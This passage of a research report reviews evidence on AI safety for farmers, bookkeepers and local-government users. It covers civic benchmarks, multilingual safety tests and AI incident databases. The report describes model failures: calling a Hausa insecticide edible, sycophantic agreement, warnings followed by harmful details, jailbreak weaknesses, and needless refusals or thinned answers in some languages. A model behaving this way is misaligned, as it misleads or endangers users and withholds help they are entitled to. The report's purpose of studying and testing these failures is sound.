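| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.1% | at least 99% | at least 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | at least 99% | at least 99% |

Average accuracy fell from 65.6% on federal questions to 62.6% on state or provincial ones and 56.7% on local ones. The gap between federal and local questions was about twice the gap between the countries with the highest and lowest accuracy. Liu and colleagues suggest that models' training data contains fewer local sources, which would explain why most models also search more on local questions.

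GPT-5.4 scored 1.9 percentage points higher on local questions than on federal ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.5 points lower. Liu and colleagues think GPT-5.4 avoided a drop partly because it searched much more often on local questions. But Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on nearly every question and had the largest drop, so how a model uses the search results must matter too.

The gap may be wider than CIVI suggests. Its questions come from official pages with plenty of useful detail, so a small town that publishes its rules badly, or not at all, is unlikely to appear in the test.

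Five people answered 150 of the questions with a search engine and unlimited time, and averaged 92.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.3% on the same questions, making about three times as many errors. The five were volunteers from the researchers' own networks who knew they were in a study, so a café owner looking up a rule between customers would probably do worse. The ten models tested now have stronger successors, so the gap may have narrowed.

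### Four ways to get an answer wrong

To find the causes of the errors, Liu and colleagues repeated each failed question with search turned off and gave the model the official page that contained the answer. If the model still got it wrong, they concluded that it had misunderstood the page. If it now got the answer right, they checked the record of its original searches. This gave four types of failure:

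- **No search.** The model answered from memory. This caused 34.5% of failures on average.
- **Wrong pages found.** The model searched but didn't retrieve the official page. This caused 37.6%.
- **Right page misused.** The model retrieved the page and still answered incorrectly, although it could answer correctly when it had only that page. This accounts for about a quarter of failures.
- **Right page misunderstood.** The model failed even with the page in front of it. This caused less than 5% of each model's failures.

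GPT-5.4 made the last type of mistake on a question about childcare subsidies in Australia. The official page says a secondary-school child who needs supervision may qualify if aged 13 or under, or 14 to 18 with a disability. The model repeated the rule correctly but chose the option that covered any child aged 13 to 18 who needs supervision. A parent who relied on that answer might expect the subsidy for a 15-year-old without a disability.

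In the first two types, which make up 72.1% of errors, the model didn't have the right page. The share ranged from 48.9% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 92.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, which rarely searched. Gemini 3 Flash would probably benefit from searching more often. DeepSeek V3.2 already searches almost every time, so it probably needs to find better pages and use them better.

Better search probably wouldn't fix all of that 72.1%. A model given only the correct page has an easier task than a model in real use, where that page may be one of ten and some of the others may be outdated or about another city. Some models that failed to find the page might have misused it if they had found it.

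When Liu and colleagues ran one search per question and gave each model the top three results, average accuracy rose by less than one percentage point over answering from memory. It rose by 10 points when the models could decide what to search for and try again. A city buying a chatbot "with search" should therefore ask whether it can do the same. Limiting the search to official pages isn't enough either, since MyCity drew on the city's own website and still gave illegal advice.

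Residents can't judge an answer by its links alone. Depending on the model, an average of 63–71% of the cited pages were from a suitable government website, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model, was in the lower half of that range.

### Do models say when they don't know?

CIVI scores declining to answer the same as answering wrongly, so it can't show whether a model declines when it should. The multiple-choice format also differs from real use. The correct answer is always among the options, which may help the model, but the wrong options are designed to mislead it. Each question also makes clear which government it concerns, while a resident may forget to mention the town.

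*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested models' written answers and counted how often the models declined to answer. Its dataset, CitizenQuery-UK, has 22,066 questions and expected answers from gov.uk, the British government's website. The AI model Qwen 2.5 72B wrote them for imaginary people of different ages, incomes and education levels, in a style based on online forum posts. The questions cover national government, so the results are weak evidence of how well models answer questions about a town council's rules.

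The February 2026 paper covers eleven models, which answered from memory. Seven of them (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-20B, Kimi K2, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B) received 7,355 of the questions. The other four (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and o3) received 500.

The models almost never declined to answer. Kimi K2 declined most often, at 1.37%, and Qwen3-32B never did. The software that detected refusals wrongly flagged about 0.67% of normal answers, so most of the other rates are too low to distinguish from zero. Giving the models three sample answers raised the highest rate only to 1.58%.

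GPT-5.2's median score was 0.96 out of 1, but a minority of very poor answers pulled its average down to 0.81. Residents who asked those questions would rarely have got "I don't know" instead of a bad answer. A low rate of "I don't know" responses would be fine if the answers were reliably correct, since gov.uk has an answer to every question.

The paper doesn't show whether models declined the questions they would otherwise have got wrong, which matters most for safety. A model that declined 1% of questions at random would be no safer than one that answered everything. Majithia and colleagues also counted an answer with a warning, such as advice to consult an expert, as a normal answer. That seems reasonable, since MyCity's warnings didn't make its answers more accurate, but a specific warning that a deadline may be wrong could still help someone.

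### When a long answer scores too well

The accuracy scores in CitizenQuery-UK are harder to trust than the refusal rates. As in Digital Green's test of farming advice, software splits each answer into claims, and an AI grader compares them with the expected answer. The score again combines precision and recall, but here recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of expected facts, capped at 1. A model could therefore get full marks by repeating one correct fact enough times, although a human check found that the software rarely produced overlapping claims.

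Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.87, even though its answers contained about 17 more claims than the expected answers did. If an expected answer has 10 facts and the model makes 27 claims, it needs about 21 supported claims to score 0.87, which is about twice the number of facts. Some of those claims may be different parts of the same fact. The grader, the small model Llama 3.1 8B, may also have accepted claims that the expected answer didn't support, though Majithia and colleagues report that its judgments agreed well with those of humans on a sample of outputs.

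The opposite error is also possible, because a true and useful claim gets no credit if the expected answer leaves it out. CIVI and CitizenQuery-UK, like most of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, do not weight mistakes by the harm they could do.

### Systems that don't answer questions

The two benchmarks and the auditors' tests of MyCity's answers would miss failures in many of the other systems on New York's list. The city's child-welfare agency uses a statistical model to rank about 50,000 investigations a year by the risk of severe harm to a child. Reviewers check the paperwork and casework in about 3,000 of the highest-risk cases. If the model ranks a child in danger too low, the case doesn't get this extra review, and nobody sees a wrong answer.

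The agency tested this model on 205,241 past records. The city's public description gives the size of the test but not the result, so an outsider can't tell how many of the children who later came to harm were in the group selected for review. Another model helps identify families for 100 housing vouchers by predicting who will apply for a homeless shelter. It was tested on 34,508 records, also without a published result. In both cases people make the later decisions, which limits the damage from a bad ranking but can't help a family that never came to their attention.

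Other municipal uses of AI need different tests. An app that sorts residents' photos could send a report of a broken traffic light to the wrong department. AI-written minutes could record a decision that the council never made, and a mistake in handling an emergency call could delay an ambulance. Cities could check for some of these failures with material they already have. They could compare AI-written minutes with recordings of meetings, or run old emergency calls through the software and compare its output with what the callers turned out to need.

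## Do models behave as safely in low-resource languages as in English?

Models mostly behave less safely in low-resource languages than in English, although the gap varies a lot between models. They are more likely to help with harmful requests, agree with false statements and misunderstand ordinary words. Most of the evidence comes from small or older models, and very little of it concerns farming, bookkeeping or local government.

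### Which languages researchers study

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review of nearly 300 papers on language-model safety, in which Yong and colleagues found a widening gap between the amount of research on English and on other languages. Over five years, the yearly number of papers about English alone rose from 6 to 118, while the number covering any other language rose from 1 to 35. Even Mandarin Chinese, the second most studied language, had about a tenth as much research as English.

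The gap between the number of papers on English and the number on other languages grew quickly, but the share covering other languages was about the same in the last two years, at 24% and 23%. Research on other languages seems to be growing about as fast as research on English, from a much smaller base.

Lemofouet and colleagues searched for work on safety in low-resource languages and kept 50 of about 1,500 papers. Most of the others were duplicates or off topic, so the drop is weak evidence of how neglected the subject is. The 50 papers include several safety benchmarks built around local risks in Southeast Asia, at least two for South Asia, and one for Kazakh and Russian. The team describes only three for African languages, and one of those is mainly about truthfulness. The review covered only papers written in English, so it may have missed some local work.

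Africa has more than 2,000 languages. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by how soon researchers could include them in safety benchmarks. It considers how much text is available, how well models translate into the language, how many people speak it, and whether a country where people speak it has a national AI policy. It rates 15 languages (including Hausa, Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba) "fully ready", 10 "mostly ready" and 33 "emerging". The rest, more than 1,900 languages, need basic resources first.

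"Ready" means researchers could build a test, not that models are safe in the language. The ranking also favours languages that models already handle fairly well, which is practical but leaves the people most likely to get bad answers until last.

A language can also appear on a benchmark's list and still get very little testing. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 20 datasets that cover Hausa, Swahili or French. They warn that a dataset advertised as covering 14 languages may contain only a few hundred prompts in one of them, all machine-translated and checked by a single person. They found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content for Hausa or Swahili. A developer could truthfully report a safety test in Hausa without checking how its chatbot responds to a suicidal Hausa speaker.

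### Three kinds of failure

A model can fail a Hausa speaker in three ways:

- **Harmful requests.** It may carry out a request that its English safeguards would have stopped, which most studies find is more common in low-resource languages.
- **Bad answers to ordinary questions.** It may misunderstand the question, or give advice that is wrong or dangerous.
- **Needless refusals.** It may decline a reasonable request, or leave out useful details for the sake of safety.

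Most multilingual safety research is about harmful requests. The farmers, bookkeepers and residents in this report are more likely to suffer from bad answers and needless refusals.

*All Languages Matter* (2023) compared the safety of four models across ten languages. ChatGPT had the most trouble with prompts that weren't openly violent but could lead to physical harm in ways that take some common sense to recognize. A question about mixing two farm chemicals would be an example. That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, but few later benchmarks have focused on this kind of question.

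### Insecticide as a health food

In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language*, Inuwa-Dutse (2025) reports that GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download, gave dangerous answers in Hausa, which has an estimated 100 million to 200 million speakers. Inuwa-Dutse questioned the model through a public website, usually starting with a neutral request and then adding a misleading assumption. The model presented *fiya-fiya*, a common insecticide, and *shinkafar bera*, a rat poison, as safe for people to eat. In a survey of 61 people, 98% said these products were toxic, and the rest didn't know them.

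In the published examples, the model probably failed to recognize the names of two poisons and guessed at their meanings. Asked about the health benefits of *fiya-fiya*, it replied that the word meant moringa leaves, which people eat. It described *shinkafar bera* as a kind of locust. This explanation is simpler than Inuwa-Dutse's, which is that polite phrases such as "thank you" led the model to relax its safeguards. If it is right, training the model to refuse dangerous requests wouldn't help much, because the model failed to recognize that the question was about poison.

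The model also gave planting dates for spaghetti. Inuwa-Dutse had asked when to grow it, and the model recommended the first half of May.

These were leading questions, written for a competition to find the model's flaws. The paper doesn't report the number of prompts or compare the answers with those to the same questions in English, so it can't show the error rate or the size of the language gap. The survey suggests that few Hausa speakers would eat the insecticide whatever a chatbot told them. A more realistic danger is that a farmer uses a product's local name when asking how to store or dilute it, and gets instructions for something else. Testers could check for this cheaply with a list of the names that farmers and market traders use for common pesticides.

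### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

If a farmer writes that doubling the pesticide dose will kill the pests faster, a safe model has to disagree. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how readily six small and medium-sized models agree with users in 38 languages. For each opinion or request, they prepared one reply that agreed and one that disagreed or refused, then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two replies.

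All six models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Aya Expanse 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Sarvam-M) favoured agreement more often in languages almost absent from their training, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in well-resourced languages. The increase ranged from 11 percentage points for Llama to 36 for Sarvam-M.

Dangerous topics got no extra protection. Qwen's rate of agreement rose by 18 points on neutral topics and by 20 points on dangerous ones, such as drug use and illegal activities. In the least-resourced languages, several models preferred the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics.

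The models chose between two prepared replies and might have written something quite different themselves, so these percentages aren't rates of harmful answers in real conversations. The comparison between languages is still useful because the method doesn't depend on how well the model writes.

More encouragingly, Shah and colleagues found that Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M had almost no gap between well-resourced languages and a middle group that includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. They attribute this to training aimed at those languages. The benefit didn't extend to Khmer or Lao, so developers may have to repeat this training for each group of languages.

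### Needless refusals and thinner answers

Safety training can make a model less useful. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) tested whether speakers of some languages lose more than others. It compared four models with copies modified to remove most of their tendency to refuse. Each model and its copy answered harmless questions that sounded sensitive, and GPT-5-mini picked the more helpful answer without considering safety. The *safety cost* is the share of questions on which the modified copy won.

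If the copy won 60% of the time in Korean and 50% in English (invented numbers), Korean speakers' disadvantage would be 10 points larger than English speakers'. The August 2026 paper tested Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-32B. Speakers of Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai generally had a larger disadvantage than English speakers. With Qwen3, the disadvantage was small in some languages, but only because the model's safeguards often failed to work there.

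On two of the three sets of questions, outright refusals explained little of the difference. The models answered, but gave fewer practical steps and less complete information. A farmer who asks how to kill rats in a grain store might get general advice about hygiene but not be told where to put the bait. Users who get a refusal can look for help elsewhere, but they can't easily tell when an answer leaves something out. All five languages have far more digital text than Hausa, so speakers of low-resource languages may lose more than these results show.

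A model that can barely write Hausa will rarely write anything harmful in it, so a high safety score can be misleading. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, October 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 harmful prompts in Hausa. By the paper's measure, the model refused every one, but 96% of its replies were in very poor Hausa, and it often failed to engage with the prompt at all. It scored only 26% for helpfulness on 200 harmless prompts.

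After further training on 3,000 examples that people had corrected, the model wrote better refusals but wrongly refused 40.5% of harmless prompts, up from 9.6%. Adding 7,000 uncorrected machine translations lowered the rate to 24.5%. Another round of training, which trained the model to prefer some answers over others, lowered it to 11%, but the quality of the model's Hausa refusals fell almost to its original level. None of the versions was safe, helpful and fluent at the same time.

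### What the safety institutes found

National AI safety institutes have run the most ambitious official test of this kind, led by Singapore with help from government bodies in Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how they tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) in ten languages. They translated over 6,000 prompts about five kinds of harm: privacy violations, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual-property violations and *jailbreaking*, which means getting around a model's safeguards.

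An AI grader judged whether each answer was acceptable, people then checked its decisions, and the published scores use the human verdicts. Averaged across languages, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, but stayed within about 10–15% of the English results. The two models differed by about as much, so the choice of model could matter as much to a user as the choice of language. Vij and colleagues don't reveal which model got which score, so a city or charity can't use this result to choose between them.

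The table shows how often people disagreed with the AI grader in each language, along with the main problems the institutes noticed.

| Language | Human–AI disagreement | Notable results |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | At least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of jailbreak attempts |
| Telugu | 15.0% | Some invented or meaningless text; warnings followed by harmful details |
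| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% | Warnings followed by harmful details |
| Farsi | 8.9% | More invented or meaningless text; less useful explanations than in English |
| French | 8.3% | Refusals tended to be indirect |
| Korean | 6.7% | At least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of jailbreak attempts |
| Kiswahili (Swahili) | 5% or less | Same weakness on jailbreaks; the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points |
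| Malay | 5% or less | Some answers slipped into similar languages |
| Cantonese | 5% or less | Unacceptable answers about as common as in English |
| English | 5% or less | Worse on privacy than the best other language, by about 8 and 14 points |

The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. The AI grader often credited the warning but failed to detect the harmful information.

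Disagreement this frequent is a serious problem for automated testing, because if a grader is wrong about nearly one Japanese answer in five, its errors could be larger than the language gap it is supposed to measure. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes said in an early statement, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), that discrepancies were especially common in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. In the full figures, however, Japanese has the highest rate of disagreement despite having plenty of digital text, and Swahili, with much less text, has one of the lowest.

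The languages also didn't all get the same test. For Cantonese, testers used only prompts about privacy and intellectual property. Jailbreak prompts caused the most disagreement in every language tested with them except English, so Cantonese may look better partly because testers left them out. The institutes ran most tests only once, and many languages had few human reviewers.

The five categories mostly concern people who want to do something wrong, so a Telugu farmer would learn little from the scores about whether either model can explain a pesticide label. The notes about meaningless text are more relevant. In one example, a model answered a Telugu question about a person's parents with a muddle of Telugu and English that included unrelated details about a film star.

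A follow-up, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), moved closer to business uses by testing AI agents in English and eight other languages. It covers leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, and the first two matter to bookkeepers. But Onuoha and colleagues point out that a good Swahili test of fraud doesn't show how a model handles hate speech or self-harm in Swahili.

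### Why English safety training doesn't carry over

Models see very little text in African languages during training. Azime and colleagues found that these languages make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of non-English web text, compared with 13.3% for Russian alone. Across 14 African languages, GPT-4o generally did better in those with more text. The rank correlation between amount of text and performance, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly, was 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation, though 14 languages are too few for a precise estimate.

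Models also split text into pieces called *tokens*. A common English word may be one token, while a word in an underrepresented language may be split into many. Shah and colleagues found that models agreed with users more often in languages with more tokens per word. Splitting words into many tokens may weaken what a model has learned about safety, but these languages also tend to have little training text, so the two causes are hard to separate.

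The second shortage is of *preference data*, people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Developers use these judgments to teach models what to refuse and how to be helpful. Few exist in low-resource languages, so researchers often translate English ones. The Hausa training set above was translated from English with Google Translate, which softened some harmful examples, so human editors had to restore their meaning. If nobody corrects a translated test in this way, its prompts may be milder than intended and the model may look safer than it is.

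Even a perfectly translated prompt can test for the wrong harms. An English list of dangerous products won't include *fiya-fiya*, and a prompt about breaking the law may describe something that is legal elsewhere. In the institutes' exercise, the Canadian reviewers noticed that copying the T.S. Eliot poem in one prompt was not a violation in Canada, where the copyright had expired.

Deciding which harms are locally relevant is difficult even for people who know the language. Lemofouet and colleagues removed privacy violations and white-collar crime from their Hausa data because they considered those categories too Western or locally unimportant. That seems questionable, since a Nigerian shopkeeper could lose money to accounting fraud or a leak of customers' details.

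Researchers disagree about how much translation errors matter. Onuoha and colleagues report that a 2026 study by Marx and Dunaiski found that translation quality was the main reason for the remaining differences between languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found only a weak link to translation quality in 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages, and concluded that the problem has several connected causes. The second study's size makes it more persuasive as a general account, but its prompts were originally written in English, so it can't show how models handle harms that English speakers wouldn't think of.

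Lemofouet and colleagues' review cites evidence that training a model on a new language can weaken its safeguards, even when all the training material is harmless. A small organisation that trains a chatbot to improve its Hausa should therefore test its safety again.

### Recognising harm without refusing

When a model answers a harmful request in Swahili, it may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it and answered anyway. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tried to distinguish these cases by examining the internals of three small models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

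On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten well-resourced languages, 78.9% in seven languages with a moderate amount of text, and 43.9% in six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

A model represents each prompt internally as a long list of numbers. Aziz and colleagues averaged these lists for harmful prompts and for harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The result, *v*, points from "harmless" towards "harmful". They could then score any prompt by how far its own numbers, *h*, lie in that direction:

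**harmfulness score = h · v**

They calculated *v* only from well-resourced languages, but it still separated harmful from harmless prompts quite well in the other languages. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored higher than harmless ones, but lower than harmful prompts in English.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a model refuses any prompt that scores above 5. In English, harmful prompts score about 8 and harmless ones about 2. In Swahili, they score about 4 and 1. The scores still separate harmful Swahili prompts from harmless ones, but the harmful ones fall below 5, so the model answers them.

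This suggests a remedy that needs fairly little data. The team used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language to adjust the cutoff, then strengthened the "harmful" signal whenever a prompt passed it. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while needless refusals rose from 9.8% to 12.7%. A developer might be able to improve refusals in a language without collecting thousands of local examples.

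The adjustment still left about a third of harmful requests unrefused. Without local examples, it made Llama slightly worse at telling the two kinds of request apart. Most of Qwen's remaining failures occurred even after the team had strengthened the signal, so a low score can't fully explain them. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a town or farming charity that rents a model over the internet won't have.

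The remedy also can't supply missing knowledge, which matters more for ordinary users. GPT-OSS-20B seems to have mistaken an insecticide for moringa, and a stronger refusal signal wouldn't give it the word's meaning. To give safe farm advice in Hausa, a model needs Hausa vocabulary and correct facts about pesticides, as well as the ability to refuse when it should.

The results also depend on how researchers count refusals. Qwen2.5-7B refused only 28.8% of harmful requests in Aziz and colleagues' six low-resource languages, yet it scored 100% in the Hausa test. The two tests used different languages, prompts and scoring rules. Aziz and colleagues' grader looked for refusals, while the Hausa graders marked each reply as safe or unsafe, so a meaningless reply could count as safe.

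### Is the gap narrowing?

Models probably respond to simple harmful requests about as safely in low-resource languages as in English. Onuoha and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a model from around 2023 gave unsafe responses to about 83% of harmful Swahili prompts. By the time Marx and Dunaiski repeated the test on commercial models in 2026, developers had largely fixed the problem for single messages. In longer conversations, the rate of harmful responses still ranged from about 42% to 71%, depending on the model and language. Onuoha and colleagues suggest that developers fixed the failures that were easy to benchmark. That is plausible, but the high rates don't prove that a large language gap remains, because there are no English results for the same conversations.

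Models have also become more capable in African languages, which should mean fewer wrong answers. Azime and colleagues compare models on seven tasks in English and 14 African languages. Gemma 2 (27B) averaged 80.6% in English and 43.5% in the African languages, a gap of 37 points. For Gemma 3, a later model of the same size, the gap was 27 points. It was 13 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 14 for GPT-4.1. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the best current models may do better. Scores also varied between African languages. For example, Gemini was much better at sorting texts by topic in Swahili than in Wolof or Oromo.

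Evidence from India is less encouraging. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten leading models in March 2026 on prompts about caste, religion, gender, health and politics in 12 South Asian languages with over 1.2 billion speakers. Agreement across languages was only 12.8%, though this figure may overstate the inconsistency. If it counts only prompts that got the same safety verdict in all 12 languages, a model that gave its usual verdict 84% of the time in each language would score about 12%. Even then, roughly one answer in six would depend on the language of the question.

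None of these tests covers the models released in autumn 2026. They also provide little evidence about the four uses in this report. Apart from the Bengali farming benchmark, which tests chemicals and doses directly, they mostly measure refusals, opinions or general language skills.

The large developers are now paying more attention to other languages, but with different dangers in mind. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a brief on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and serious cyberattacks. The Forum acknowledges that safety training rarely takes place outside English and that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 languages. It suggests full testing for high-priority languages, basic testing for others, and at least a minimum level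 of safety for low-resource ones.

Some of this work could help ordinary users. The Forum recommends that native speakers write tests from scratch, and that testers check AI graders separately in each language. A company that hires Hausa-speaking reviewers for weapons tests could also ask them to try a few hundred everyday questions. The brief doesn't call for this, however, and the experts it recommends recruiting specialize in weapons and cybersecurity, so they may not know which pesticide a farmer means by *fiya-fiya*.

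## What do incident reports reveal, and what do they miss?

Incident reports can show that AI has harmed someone in a particular way, but not how often this happens. One of the main public collections lists a single case under "Farmers", and most of its cases under "Small business owners" are scams. The small number of reports could mean that AI does little harm in these fields, or that people rarely notice the harm, connect it to AI and report it.

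### Three collections built mostly from news

An *incident* is an event in which the use of an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit one to the AI Incident Database (AIID), usually by sending in a news article. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions and 1,460 published incidents by about May 2026. Only 123 named contributors made 84% of the submissions. Most of them submit articles they happen to read, though some also run keyword searches or use translation software to find cases in other languages. With so few contributors, one person who followed farming news in Hindi could noticeably change the database's coverage of farming.

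Human editors then check each submission under the criteria in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which are a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, actual or narrowly avoided harm, and adequate evidence. A wrong answer that nobody relied on usually doesn't qualify, and neither does an error that occurs only in testing. The database therefore leaves out most of the failures that researchers have found in farm advice, tax returns and Hausa conversations. For example, GPT-OSS-20B mistook an insecticide for moringa leaves, but this would have become an incident only if someone had acted on the answer and been harmed or nearly harmed.

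The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, automatically collects news reports of AI incidents. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day. The OECD uses language models to find stories about AI incidents and *hazards*, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm, and to label each one with details such as the country, industry and type of harm. The OECD doesn't state which languages the articles are in, and it is still developing a way for the public to submit cases.

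In May 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 14,900 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AIID. More than a third of the entries were hazards, and an article that appears more than four days after an event may create a second entry for it, so the monitor had not necessarily found ten times as much harm. Some entries describe no harm, including an "AI incident" that was a study in which an AI system gave better CPR instructions than emergency dispatchers. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots were linked to suicide or self-harm. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases after removing duplicates and general stories.

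MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify 1,600 AIID incidents by cause, type of harm, severity and other features, but adds no cases of its own (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *How is AI harming us?*). A severity rating would help compare a crop failure with a deepfake scam, but people find severity hard to judge. In a small check described in *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026), two expert reviewers independently rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched or beat that low score.

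### One farmer, several scams and a tax chatbot

The AIID's four main tag fields record who developed a system, who deployed it, whom it harmed and what kind of system it was. None records the sector or the language of the conversation, so researchers can't easily count incidents in farming or in Hausa. Tags for the people harmed are a rough substitute.

The AI Incident Database's *Farmers* page lists one incident, the loss of Wu's sesame. The loss became a public record only after many steps. The crop had withered by the day after spraying, so the damage was obvious to Wu. Agricultural technicians identified fomesafen as the likely cause, and Wu knew that the spraying plan had come from a chatbot. He took his story to the Chinese outlet Litchi News. Other Chinese sites picked it up, followed by a Taiwanese outlet and an Indian newspaper's English-language site. The database's *Incident 1654*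 dates the event to 10 July 2026, about a month before one of the Chinese articles it cites.

Even in this well-covered case, some reported details are unconfirmed or wrong. According to the AIID, nobody has publicly confirmed which AI product Wu used, so the reports that name Doubao may be wrong. The OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026) makes the 150-mu field six times too large, probably because "mu" was mistranslated as "acres". One of the machine-translated headlines in the AIID contains the same mistake.

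None of the three incidents on the AI Incident Database's *Small business owners* page involves bookkeeping. In one, spammers used an OpenAI model to write messages for at least 80,000 websites. In another, a call centre in Georgia allegedly used deepfakes and AI-written scripts to defraud over 6,000 people. In the third, Mohammed Yusuf, who runs a small business in Ilorin, Nigeria, responded in July 2026 to a TikTok ad, apparently made with AI, that impersonated the payments company OPay and promised a free payment terminal. He lost about 150,000 naira (around $109), nearly all his business capital.

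The AI Incident Database's separate *small businesses* tag includes a case closer to an ordinary business error. In 2024, Meta's automated advertising system reportedly exceeded some firms' daily budgets. The owners had chosen to use the system, and nobody was trying to cheat them. The same would be true of a firm whose AI bookkeeper paid the wrong bill.

Tax cases have a similar mix. The AI Incident Database's *Canadian taxpayers* page includes Charlie, a chatbot at Canada's national tax agency that reportedly gave the public wrong or incomplete information about filing taxes. Audits uncovered this problem and many of MyCity's failures. The OECD's *AI-Driven Tax Scams Surge in the US During Filing Season* (2026) describes criminals who use AI to impersonate tax officials. Neither case involves software that filled in a small firm's return incorrectly.

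Scams may dominate incident reports because they are easy to recognise as harm and often leave a victim who wants to complain. In an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, 51% of incidents were deliberate. Giving a farmer the wrong dose or a shop owner the wrong tax figure would fall among the rest, where there may be no culprit and no obvious sign of error.

A tag search can also miss relevant cases. An editor might file the poisoning of a farm worker under "Workers", or a bad tax answer under "Chatbot users". Cases from local government could be scattered across tags for particular cities, agencies and groups of residents. The single farming incident is only what was found under one tag, and the database may include others.

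### Why the more harmful use can look safer

The number of reports depends on much more than how dangerous a system is:

**reported incidents = exposure × harm rate × chance that someone notices the harm, traces it to AI and reports it**

Here is an example with invented numbers. People use AI a million times in each of two fields.

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
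| Harms | 100 | 500 |
| Share of harms that someone notices | 80% | 50% |
| Share of those that someone traces to AI | 50% | 20% |
| Share of those that someone reports | 50% | 10% |
| Overall chance that a harm is reported | 20% | 1% |
| Reports | 20 | 5 |

Field B causes five times as much harm but looks four times safer in the reports. Half the harms go unnoticed, and most of the rest drop out of the count over the next two steps, though no single step in field B is extraordinarily unlikely.

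Dead plants are easy to notice, but a harvest that is 10% smaller because of badly timed fertiliser looks like the result of poor weather. Even a farmer who sees the damage may blame the seed or the drone operator. If a pesticide salesman used AI to prepare his recommendation, the farmer has no way to trace the mistake to the AI. Most farmers also have nobody obvious to report it to, unless they approach a news outlet, as Wu did.

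Incident reports can miss mistakes that AI software makes on tax returns. A business owner who pays too little may hear from the tax office a year later, and one who misses a deduction may never find out. The return doesn't show whether a wrong figure came from the owner, an accountant or the software. Owners who owe a penalty have good reason to keep quiet, and a journalist is unlikely to write about a $300 fine.

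An applicant who is wrongly refused a permit will notice the refusal, but may not realise that it was wrong or that the city used AI to reach it. If a chatbot wrongly tells a café owner that she doesn't qualify for a permit for outdoor tables, she may not apply, so there would be no refusal to appeal. A successful appeal would leave a record, but the city could correct the decision without mentioning AI.

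Usage matters just as much. Farmer.Chat is used far more than MyCity was, so one harmful answer from each would imply very different harm rates. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to use incident counts to compare safety without a good measure of use and a clear account of what the data leave out.

### How much goes unreported?

Mengesha and colleagues give the clearest numerical example, though on a different subject. They estimated how many conversations American users had in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They combined OpenAI's published data on such conversations with figures on chatbot use, and assumed other companies' chatbots were similar to ChatGPT.

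| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID incidents | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

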